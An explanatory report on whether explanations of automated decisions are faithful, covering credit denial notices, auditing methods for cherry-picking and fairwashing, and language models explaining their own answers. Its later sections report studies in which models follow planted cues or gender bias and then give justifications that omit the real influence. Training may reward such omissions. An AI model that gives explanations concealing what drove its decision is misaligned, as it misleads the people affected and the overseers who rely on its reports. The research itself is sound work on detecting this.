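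| Reasons named | Numbers for A, B, C, D | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C and D | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different pair does best on each measure, as marked in bold. Naming A and B gives the best possible infidelity because the numbers match the effect of replacing each input separately. But if the tester keeps A and B and replaces C and D, the score falls from 20 to 1. A and B are therefore the worst pair on sufficiency, and C and D are the best on comprehensiveness.

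The three measures disagree because they test different claims. A lender that lists two reasons might mean that they would have been enough for a refusal, or that the refusal depended on them. The list does not show which is meant, so Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure must depend on the explanation's purpose.

Regulation B only slightly limits how lenders choose which reasons to give. Its official commentary describes two example methods and allows others. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. As the loan example showed, changing the comparison can change the main reason from credit use to income.

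A notice that names a factor the model never uses is false on any of these measures, so a lender can establish this without deciding what "principal" means. The choice of measure becomes contentious when several factors contributed and the notice has room for only a few.

### How researchers at Wells Fargo choose the reasons

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure for selecting the reasons given in a credit denial notice. Nair, Feng and their colleagues all worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the method.

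The lender uses a model to predict the probability *p* that an applicant will default, and refuses anyone above a cut-off. It converts *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which rise with the risk. It then picks a reference, such as the profile of an applicant it would approve, and divides the difference between the applicant's log-odds and the reference's among the factors.

If the model adds up its inputs, each factor's share is its own contribution to the difference. If factors interact, the share depends on the order in which the lender switches them from the reference's values to the applicant's. The procedure uses Baseline Shapley, which averages each factor's share over every possible order. This method adapts a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players.

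With two factors, write *f*(D, A) for the log-odds when the first factor has the declined applicant's value and the second has the approved reference's. The first factor's share is:

½[*f*(D, D) − *f*(A, D)] + ½[*f*(D, A) − *f*(A, A)]

The first factor's share is its average effect, with the second factor set once to the applicant's value and once to the reference's. The second factor's share is calculated the same way, and the two shares add up to the whole difference. With two factors, the calculation needs only the model's outputs for four combinations of values. With three it needs eight, and in general each extra factor doubles the number, although there are shortcuts for models with only simple interactions. Anyone who can query the model and see its scores could repeat the calculation if they knew the reference.

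Shanklin and colleagues use a numerical example to show what the method can miss. An applicant has a short credit history and high credit utilisation (she uses much of her limit). Together these add 4 to her log-odds of default, multiplying the odds by about 55, but either one alone adds nothing. She also has a delinquency, or late payment, which adds 3, and several recent credit inquiries, which add 2.5. These last two effects are independent of everything else.

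| Factor | Baseline Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the procedure switches credit history to the applicant's value before it switches utilisation, history adds nothing and utilisation adds 4. In the opposite order, history adds the 4. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilisation would lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

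Suppose she needed a fall of 3.5 to get the loan, and the credit bureau had misreported her utilisation. Correcting the error would have got her the loan, but the notice gives her no reason to look for it. She would check her payment record and her inquiries, find both accurate and conclude that the lender was right to refuse her. Both stated reasons are true, so the harm comes entirely from the notice's omission of utilisation.

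The formal measures give conflicting results when this notice is compared with one that names utilisation and the delinquency. The original notice scores better on sufficiency (4 against 6.5, where lower is better) but worse on comprehensiveness (5.5 against 7, where higher is better). A lender that validated its notices only on sufficiency could approve the original without discovering the problem.

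Nair and colleagues have a good reason for splitting the joint effect, because the last column of the table counts the same 4 twice. Its figures add up to 13.5, although the applicant's log-odds are only 9.5 above the reference. Ranking factors by their individual effects also fails in other cases. If a model added a single penalty of 4 when history, utilisation or both were poor, an applicant with both problems would still face the penalty after correcting one. Each factor would appear to have no effect, while Baseline Shapley would still give each 2. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose individual effects as a replacement rule. They argue that a lender using the Shapley ranking must explain why dividing up responsibility should matter more than directing applicants to the changes or errors with the greatest effect.

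In this example, the lender could avoid the choice by listing all four factors, which the official comments allow. With ten or twenty factors, it would still have to decide which to leave out.

The lender must also choose the reference. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use values at or near the best possible for every factor, and suggest a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. Their own example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. They also consider the nearest point at which the applicant would have been approved, but worry that this reference would vary between applicants and be hard to explain to customers. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the pass mark because the notice is meant to tell applicants where they fell short of approval. This choice also fits one of the sample methods in the official comments.

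The shares add up exactly to the difference whatever reference the lender uses. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a correct total therefore does not show that the reference was appropriate. An auditor who checked only the total would overlook the choice of reference, even though it determined which reasons came first.

### Do commercial tools find the right reasons?

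Many lenders would buy software to produce these explanations, and they need to know whether it works on their model. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with researchers from Stanford to test tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, July 2023) presents the updated results.

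Every company had to explain the same four credit models: a logistic regression (a traditional statistical model), a small neural network, a model built from many decision trees, and a large neural network that used hundreds of items from credit reports. Four companies also supplied their own models. All the models used real credit bureau data on a representative sample of US consumers from 2009 to 2017.

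The researchers used each tool to identify which features had led a model to reject particular applicants. They then checked whether other applicants with similar values for those features were also likely to be rejected, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell when they improved the features. The second test resembles comprehensiveness, but it usefully compares the fall with what happened when the researchers improved features picked at random, or features closely correlated with the ones the tool had identified.

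Some tools reliably passed, but others did no better than the correlated features, or even the random ones. A lender using a weaker tool might never notice, because almost anything in a credit report sounds like a reasonable ground for refusing a loan. The weak tools performed poorly on both simple and complex models, although the gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex ones.

The more accurate tools also tended to agree with one another, especially once the researchers grouped related features. For example, a complex model might treat mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate features, and two tools might pick different ones. They agree once those features are grouped as "mortgage delinquency". But a group can be too broad for a notice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* gives the example of a group of features about revolving credit, such as credit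 cards. A high share for the group does not show whether the applicant's problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. An applicant whose limit the bureau had recorded wrongly would need to know which.

The study shows that a lender can meaningfully test its tool without knowing the "true" reasons in advance, by checking whether it beats a random choice. The study does not establish that even the best tools found the most important factors, because the researchers did not know the correct answers for real data and could only compare the tools with each other and with the benchmarks. Their models had also gone through much less testing and revision than those that lenders use.

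The researchers also could not test how well the tools' findings translated into the reasons that lenders write in their notices, because the data provider had masked the descriptions of some features. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's notices went wrong at this step, when employees had to fit the model's decision to a menu of reasons. A lender that has validated its explanation software would still have to compare the finished notice with the model.

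## What an outside auditor can establish

A lender can test its own notices by running its model as often as it likes. A regulator, a journalist or a group of rejected applicants usually has less access. The lender may let them query the model, show them some of its code, or give them only the notices it has already sent. Some companies will also have something to hide, and they can produce explanations that conceal what their models rely on.

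### A true explanation chosen from several

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who applies for a loan. The lender uses a model with three inputs (income, gender and years worked) and turns her down. When she asks why, the lender tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. Alice gets a raise, applies again two years later and gets the loan. The lender never tells her that it would have approved her first application if she had been a man with the same income and years worked.

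Both statements are true of the model. Anyone who tests the one Alice received by resubmitting her application with the higher income and the two extra years will get an approval and conclude that the lender told the truth. But the lender had said it preferred explanations that change as few inputs as possible. By that rule, it should have told her about gender, because that explanation changes one input instead of two.

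A lender could have a respectable reason for leaving gender out of its explanation. Applicants want to know what they can do differently, and learning that a man would have got the loan wouldn't help Alice improve her next application. But that fact would have alerted her to possible discrimination. In CK's case, the CJEU accepted counterfactual explanations without saying which one a company must give when several are true.

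An auditor who can query the model can test the model rather than the explanation, without having to work out the lender's motives. When the auditor submits Alice's application with only the gender changed, the model approves it, which shows that gender made the difference. This test is easy here because there are only three inputs and gender is an obvious one to try. It is harder if the model has hundreds of inputs, several of which indirectly reveal a person's gender.

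### Full access, partial access and letters alone

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the company's own procedure ranks another higher. The procedure consists of the model, the method that searches for counterfactuals and the rule for choosing between them. An auditor may know all, some or none of these.

The experiments used Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The explanations came from DiCE, a tool that swaps randomly chosen inputs for other people's values until the prediction changes. Its results depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. The simulated company avoided explanations that changed a person's sex, marital status or family relationship, without telling the auditor.

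The auditor with full access had the model, the code, the seeds and the company's stated rule, and could regenerate all ten candidate explanations for each person. Checking ten people was enough to show that the company sometimes broke its rule when it claimed to choose the explanation with the smallest overall change. The auditor found no violations among the same ten people when the company claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changed inputs, because no candidate changed fewer inputs than the one the company gave. Among the first 100 people, the auditor found eight who should have received a different explanation.

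If eight bad cases per 100 people is typical, an auditor who picks ten people at random has a 43% chance of finding none. The auditor would need to pick 36 people for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Even a large sample tests only the procedure the company says it used. Hinns and colleagues show that two reasonable rules can select different explanations for the same person, in this case a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. If the rule is to change the fewest inputs, the best of five candidate explanations is that she would need to earn €3,000 more and be a man. If the rule is to make the smallest overall change, with inputs on a common scale, the best is that she would need to earn €1,000 more, have a permanent job and be a year older. An auditor who learns the rule only afterwards cannot tell whether the company chose it before or after seeing the candidates.

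An auditor with partial access may lack the seeds or be unable to see the model, so it can't regenerate the exact candidates. It might instead test whether the company's explanations are worse, on average, than honest ones would be. Hinns and colleagues tried this with 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over the same 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any input and the other could not change the sensitive ones. The restricted run needed fewer changes than the unrestricted one in 25 pairs. Changing the seed also had a large effect on two other common measures of quality, and switching to a different search method within DiCE had a larger effect.

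The restricted run did no better in the other 75 pairs, so the averages are somewhat informative. But an auditor usually sees one set of explanations from a company, not 100 matched pairs, and one set could easily fall within the normal range.

Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor who has only the explanations cannot detect cherry-picking without some assumption about the model, the search method or the rule. The auditor can sometimes catch a different falsehood. Suppose a company says its model adds up points, but its letters imply that it approves women only above €50,000 and men only below that amount. No such model could do that, so the company must have misdescribed either the model or the way it produced the letters.

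An auditor can prove that a company cherry-picked by finding one better explanation that it should have given, but can rule out cherry-picking only by checking every explanation the procedure could have produced. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust fixed, reproducible procedures more than later detection. They want companies to disclose every setting and seed and the amount of computation, measured in search steps because a time limit would give different results on a faster computer. If the search has to be random, a policy should set the seeds so that the company can't pick them. Regulators in a sector such as banking would agree on standard methods and ranking rules.

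This would leave companies much less room to choose a convenient explanation, but it might not have helped Alice. A standard might exclude gender from every explanation because applicants can't act on it, and the lender would then have sent her the same letter with the regulator's approval. A regulator that adopted such a standard would need to test models for discrimination separately.

### How many letters would a group need?

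Rejected applicants could also pool their letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how much such a group could learn. It considers explanations that make a simple claim about everyone whose details fall within certain limits. For example, the lender in the points example could write, "We refuse applicants who earn under £45,000 and use more than 80% of their credit limit." The group could look for other people who fit this description and see whether the lender refused them too.

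In this set-up, the auditor receives a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation for each. The auditor first sets a tolerance, such as accepting an explanation if it is wrong for fewer than 10% of the people in the explanation's region, and must then estimate what share of the company's explanations fail this standard.

The difficulty depends on the share of the population in the smallest region, written λ. Let ε be the error that the auditor will accept in its estimate, and let *c* and *k* be fixed constants. If the sample is no larger than

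*c* / (ε × λ^(1 − *k*ε))

then for any auditing method there is some model and some set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. When ε is small, the sample has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that succeeds with a sample that grows at about this rate, so the limit is close to the best possible.

If an explanation covers one applicant in 100, a sample of 10,000 should include about 100 people on whom to test it. If it covers one in a million, finding that many people would take a sample of about 100 million. Explanations become this narrow quickly, since restricting each of 20 unrelated inputs to values that half the population has leaves one person in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

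A company can't always avoid this by giving broader explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the model labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. Any explanation that draws a straight boundary around a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one case in a billion.

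The paper concludes that a group of users can never guarantee that a company's explanations are trustworthy, and that only an auditor with more access to the model could do so. This result is about the worst case. According to the paper, some explanations of ordinary tables of data with few inputs can be audited, and its framework does not cover attributions based on Shapley values, such as the method from Wells Fargo. A group can also disprove a categorical claim with one counterexample. For instance, if the lender says that it refuses everyone who fits a description, the group only needs to find one approved applicant who fits it.

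The auditor in this framework also has to wait for suitable people to appear in the sample. An auditor that can invent applications could create as many as it needs within a region. About 100 would be enough to estimate one explanation's error rate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, however small the region. The invented applications would have to resemble real ones from that region for the estimate to apply to real applicants.

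*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) confirms the limit and calculates almost exactly how much data an auditor needs when each explanation claims a single outcome for its whole region. Many small, separate regions require a lot of data, while overlapping regions require less because one person's result can help test several explanations. The paper also shows that the task can be hard even for an auditor who knows the model completely. An explanation might be wrong only for applicants with several credit cards, and whether they make up 1% or 40% of its region depends on who applies. The auditor therefore needs data about the applicants as well as the model.

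Günther, Szabados, Bhattacharjee, von Luxburg and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what recipients can learn from an explanation they know is true. The credit-use letter says that the lender would have approved the applicant at 60%. If the model could be arbitrarily complicated, she can't be certain from this what it would have decided at 59%, or at 60% with a slightly higher income. The paper proves the same for several common kinds of explanation, including attributions based on Shapley values. Pooling any finite number of ordinary counterfactuals doesn't help either, because a sufficiently complicated model could agree with all of them and still make any pattern of decisions about other people.

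A counterfactual is more informative if the company guarantees that it is the smallest change that would alter the decision, because the recipient then knows that every smaller change would have failed. The search methods companies use in practice do not provide this guarantee. Explanations also become informative if the recipient knows that the model is simple, such as a decision tree with only a few splits. The standard is strict because it covers only what someone can rule out with certainty, and the paper leaves open what they could conclude with high probability. But the result gives regulators a reason to make companies disclose a limit on the model's complexity along with the explanation.

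### Methods for detecting misleading explanations

Some tests work with less than full access, but each needs particular data and looks for a particular problem.

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, deal with companies that explain a complicated model by giving the auditor a simple stand-in. They want to know whether the stand-in makes the model look fairer than it is. An auditor might simply compare how often the model and the stand-in approve men and women, but even an honest stand-in will usually understate the difference. Let *T* be the share of people approved by the model whom the stand-in also approves, and *F* the share of people refused by the model whom the stand-in approves. If *T* and *F* are the same for both groups, then

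gap in the stand-in = (*T* − *F*) × gap in the model

Suppose the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the stand-in approves 90% of the applicants the model approves (*T*) and 10% of those the model rejects (*F*). The stand-in then approves 58% of men and 42% of women, so it shows a gap of 16 points when the model's gap is 20, even though nobody has manipulated anything.

Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore calculate *T* and *F* separately for each group. The groups' values should be similar if the stand-in hasn't been manipulated. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the auditor treats the stand-in as manipulated. The auditor doesn't need access to the original model, but it must be able to query the stand-in. It also needs people's data, the decisions they received and whether they belong to the protected group.

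The tests of the method used the Adult dataset, COMPAS data and records from a bank's marketing campaign. The choice of threshold strongly affects how much of a gap a stand-in can hide. One model trained on the COMPAS data had a gap of 21.4 points between two groups. A stand-in that showed no gap could pass at a threshold of 0.2 on the method's scale, but at 0.1 the smallest gap that could pass was 10.7 points, half the real one. A lower threshold catches more manipulation but increases the risk that an auditor will accuse a company whose stand-in is merely inaccurate.

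*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for feature attributions called AXE. It scores an explanation without needing a known correct explanation for comparison. The test assumes that the inputs listed as important should help predict the model's output. To score the job letter, an auditor would find other applicants who had spent about a year in their jobs, ignore everything else about them, and check whether the model usually refused them too. The auditor repeats this for each person, using the inputs listed in that person's explanation. This requires a set of real cases with the model's outputs and the explanations, but no new queries.

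Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models that used lending and criminal justice data. The models relied on race or gender but had been altered so that common explanation methods would give misleading results. AXE scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones for all ten. Two older measures, which alter inputs artificially and record how the output changes, were wrong in half of their tests.

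These models were simpler than a real credit model because each used only one input to make its decisions. AXE also measures whether an input predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. It could therefore favour the false job letter, like the stand-in that gave time in the job as the reason. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) see this as a general limit in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications. They argue that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model judges different groups by the same criteria if the auditor has only observed data and makes no assumptions about cause and effect. An auditor who can change one input and rerun the model is in a better position.

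Rerunning the model helps only if it is the one the company really uses. Companies often give auditors a separate interface. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who relies on this interface alone cannot detect that a company has substituted a fairer model. They recommend comparing the interface's answers with a second source that the company can't tailor to the auditor, such as the public website. Researchers used this method during the 2024 European Parliament elections and found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one.

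The two sources need not match perfectly. In one experiment, the audit interface recorded gender but the public one showed only a first name, so the auditor guessed gender from the name and was right 94.2% of the time. Wrong guesses produce some mismatches even if the company is honest, so the auditor raises the alarm only when there are more mismatches than wrong guesses would explain. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, the auditor detected the substitution 70% of the time, and with around 340 it always did. The extra cross-checks left fewer queries for measuring how unfair the model was.

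The auditor must get its estimate of the error rate from an independent source, such as a census. If the company supplies the figure, it can overstate the normal number of mismatches and so excuse the ones it caused. The expert in CK's case had a similar worry about the comparison scores that D&B would supply.

This method compares decisions rather than explanations, but an auditor would need something like it before relying on queries to check an explanation.

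### The access an audit rule would have to grant

An audit rule would have to let the auditor send its own queries to the model that makes the decisions, including queries that change only a person's sex or another protected characteristic. The auditor would also need to choose which cases to examine. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies a version of this problem in language models, where honesty may no longer be the best strategy because an explanation can affect which of its claims the auditor tests. Choosing cases at random avoids the problem, whereas a lender that knew auditors examined only letters mentioning income would have a reason to mention something else.

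To find explanations like Alice's, the auditor would need the whole procedure for producing them, including the code, seeds and ranking rule. The company would have to file these with the regulator before sending any letters, because a procedure disclosed afterwards may be one of several it tried. It would also have to keep old versions of the model. Earnest's settlement already requires records that would let Earnest rerun old applications, but it does not give an outside auditor the right to rerun them.

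The auditor would also need records of real applicants, to build realistic test cases and to measure how often an explanation holds. To compare groups, the auditor would need to know each person's sex or race. If the company has not recorded this, the auditor would have to estimate it, as in the experiment with first names, and allow for errors in the estimates.

None of this requires the company to publish its model. The Vienna court suggested showing secret material only to a court or public authority. An audit rule could set the same limit, or could eventually accept cryptographic proofs that a particular model made a decision. But the auditor would still need evidence from outside the company, which applicants could provide by sending in their letters. The auditor could then resubmit their applications to the archived model and see whether it returned the decisions they had received.

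## Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can produce both a decision and the reasons for it, whereas a lender using a scoring model has to get the reasons from elsewhere, such as a formula, a drop-down menu or a search for counterfactuals. Organisations already use language models to screen job applications and grade written work, and they commonly supervise them by asking for an explanation of each decision, according to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026). Anyone using a chatbot can do the same. These self-explanations take almost no effort to get and usually read well, so it matters a great deal whether they are faithful.

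### How a model generates its reasons

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a bank gives the model a loan application and the model generates "refuse". If an employee then asks why, the model performs the same kind of calculation on a text containing the application, the refusal and the question. The explanation it generates is a likely continuation of that text, not a record of the calculation that led to the refusal, and no step compares the two.

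The explanation can still carry information about the model. If training has made the model likely to refuse people with high credit use, it may also have made the model likely to give high credit use as a reason. When the model generates its reasons before its answer, they can also affect the decision, because the model calculates the answer from text that includes them. Researchers call these reasons a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to generate a long one before answering. A chain of thought can still leave out something in the application that influenced the result.

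A third possibility is that models have some access to their own internal states. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, compare two examples. In the first, a model describes the process behind its own "creative" writing, which they do not accept as introspection. In the second, a model correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. They count this as minimal introspection. The bank's question about the loan is closer to the first example, because the bank is asking how a piece of text was produced.

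Asking a model for reasons may also change its decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to evidence that a request for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. A bank that adds this request to its instructions may therefore get different decisions.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can't observe a model's true reasons directly, but they can create a situation in which they know one of them. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, did this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge:

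1. They asked a model which culture built temple mounds and lived mainly on maize and squash. It chose the Mississippian culture, which is correct.
2. They asked again, after adding that a Stanford professor thought the answer was B, the Hohokam culture. The model switched to B.
3. A second language model read the response and judged whether it attributed the switch to the professor. Merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count.

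In one of the responses that passed, the model's reasoning favoured the Mississippian culture and noted that the professor had chosen otherwise, and the model deferred to the professor. But another response did not mention the professor and stated that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds. A reader who saw only that response would think the model had made an ordinary factual mistake.

The method goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that models such as GPT-3.5 justified the answer suggested by a cue without mentioning the cue. Guo, Wu and Yiu, in *Position*, cite controlled experiments in which only 1 of 426 explanations for biased answers acknowledged the source of the bias.

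Chua and Evans tested whether reasoning models did better. Their seven cues made the models switch answers about 10–30% of the time. Random variation and small changes in wording accounted for only 1–5%. The table gives the share of switched answers for which the model's reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
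|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option, after examples where it marked the right answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Responses from the reasoning models acknowledged the professor's influence much more often, but the improvement varied widely with the cue. When a user replied, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", as chatbot users often do, almost no response gave the challenge as the reason for the new answer.

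Training may explain part of the difference. Developers often train models with a reward model, which scores responses by how much people would probably like them. A reward model is given only one response, with no evidence that the cue changed the answer, so it may score a frank mention of the professor as a flaw. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a reward model, it gave higher scores to responses that left out the cue. DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers and did not score the reasoning. The evidence is indirect, because Chua and Evans could not test the reward models developers had actually used.

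Later reasoning models still left things out of their explanations. According to Luo and colleagues, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that state-of-the-art models often followed hints without crediting them (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025).

A model's explanations can also omit an influence that nobody planted. In an experiment by Matton and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues reproduce, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the older candidate, now a woman, won 70% of trials, up from 26%. None of the explanations across 100 trials gave gender as a reason. One explanation in the first version cited the younger candidate's problem-solving skills, and one in the second cited the older candidate's life experience,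 either of which would look reasonable to a rejected candidate.

### Mentioning the cue only when it mattered

Luo and colleagues distinguish incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not. The basic cue test detects only incomplete explanations, so a model that cited the professor every time would get a perfect score, even if the professor had made no difference to most of its answers.

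Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert text into many questions and measure the correlation between whether the insertion changed the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. The explanation should mention secrecy if inserting the word "secretly" changes the model's answer about Jordan's motive from helpfulness to taking credit, and leave it out if the answer stays the same.

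Suppose a cue changes the answers to 20 out of 100 questions. The model mentions the cue in 15 of those 20 cases and in 5 of the other 80. The correlation is

(15 × 75 − 5 × 5) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 0.69

A correlation of 1 would be perfect. A model that always mentioned the cue, or never did, would score zero.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) shows why both kinds of error matter. The researchers asked models why they had given an answer that agreed with a cue. The cue had changed the answer in half the cases, and in the other half the model would have given the same answer without it. Some cues were users' opinions about who was at fault in a personal dispute, and others were hints on MMLU questions.

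| Who explained the answer | Credited the user's opinion when it mattered | Credited it when it did not | Credited the MMLU hint when it mattered | Credited it when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, about itself | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, about itself | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about the 397B model | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

On the personal disputes, the two Qwen models almost never cited the user's opinion as an influence, while Claude Opus 4.8, working only from the transcript, always did. Neither approach shows when the opinion mattered. If a deployer responded to the omissions by telling its model to mention every possible influence, the model could end up citing influences that had no effect on its answer.

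Developers can train models to explain their answers more accurately, within limits. Cheah and colleagues rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted phrase if, and only if, it had changed the answer. Correlations between a phrase's effect and its mention rose from near zero to as high as 0.66. The improvement carried over to new datasets, but mostly not from one kind of insertion to another, such as from users' opinions to random words. A developer that has trained its model to admit one kind of influence therefore still has to test for others. *CRoS* (2026) tests another training method, which made models more likely to name a hint. In one example, a number-sequence problem, all seven models dropped the correct answer for the hinted one, and most then justified the wrong answer without mentioning the hint.

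### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that if an explanation reveals how a model makes decisions, it should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. In their example, a model assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients differ only in age, and the model gives them different answers. A faithful explanation of the first answer should mention age, which would help the reader predict the second.

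The test compares two predictions. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first patient, the model's answer and the details of a similar patient, and predicts the answer for that patient. It then predicts again with the explanation in view. The measure is normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 30%. NSG would be 100% if the explanations made every prediction correct, and negative if they made predictions worse.

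Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Most of the pairs came from real records that differed in at most two features, which avoided invented patients whose details made no medical sense. Five language models served as predictors.

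On average, explanations from every model raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%). The best models' explanations therefore eliminated about a third of the predictors' errors. The average NSG varied a lot by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors wrongly predict the model's next answer after reading it. This happened in 5–15% of cases, with the highest rates among very small models. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

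Mayne and colleagues tested whether the gain comes from the model's knowledge of itself by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. It fell in all five families, and they take this as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. But the substitute explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the gain seems to come from a sensible account of why any model might give that answer, which an outsider could supply.

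### Why the two tests can disagree

In a cue experiment, researchers know that the cue changed the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. The prediction test measures how useful the explanation is across many cases, but it doesn't identify everything that influenced the answer in each case. An explanation can therefore do well on the prediction test and still leave out the factor that decided someone's case.

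Suppose a lender's language model explains its decisions by citing income and credit use. An observer correctly predicts 80 out of 100 decisions without the explanations and 90 with them. The explanations halve the observer's errors, which is an NSG of 50%, higher than any of the 18 models achieved. But the ten remaining errors could all concern applicants from one postcode, whom the model refuses whatever their income. The explanations would then be informative in general but false for the people with most reason to complain. Someone would have to change the postcode and rerun the applications to find the problem.

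Mayne and colleagues criticise cue experiments because planted cues change newer models' answers less often, which leaves fewer switched answers to study. Cues still work on many models, though. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) found that three small models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt attributed the suggestion to the user's dog. Two of them also moved towards the suggestions of a predictor that the prompt described as never correct. Karvonen and colleagues collected 150 cases of each type in which a cue changed the answer of the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Because that model rarely gave a consistently wrong answer to an MMLU question, they also let the cues point to correct options.

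Luo and colleagues ran both tests on two open models released since Mayne and colleagues' study, using questions with planted hints. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B's explanations mentioned the hint 22.5% of the time and Gemma-4-12B's 12%, after adjusting for answers that would have changed by chance. An explanation that omits the deciding factor directs the predictor to the wrong one, and on a set of questions where the hint had changed the answer, the explanations made predictions worse, with an NSG of −8% for Qwen and −19% for Gemma. The Qwen result could be due to chance, but the Gemma result is clearly negative.

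The kind of task may also matter. Karvonen and colleagues took users' prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, gave them to other models and looked for unexpected behaviour. They then asked two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour. None of five predictor models did better with these explanations than with the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because they studied odd behaviour in open-ended conversations, while Mayne and colleagues used tidy records with a yes-or-no answer. If so, a self-explanation should be more informative about a loan decision than about a chatbot's advice.

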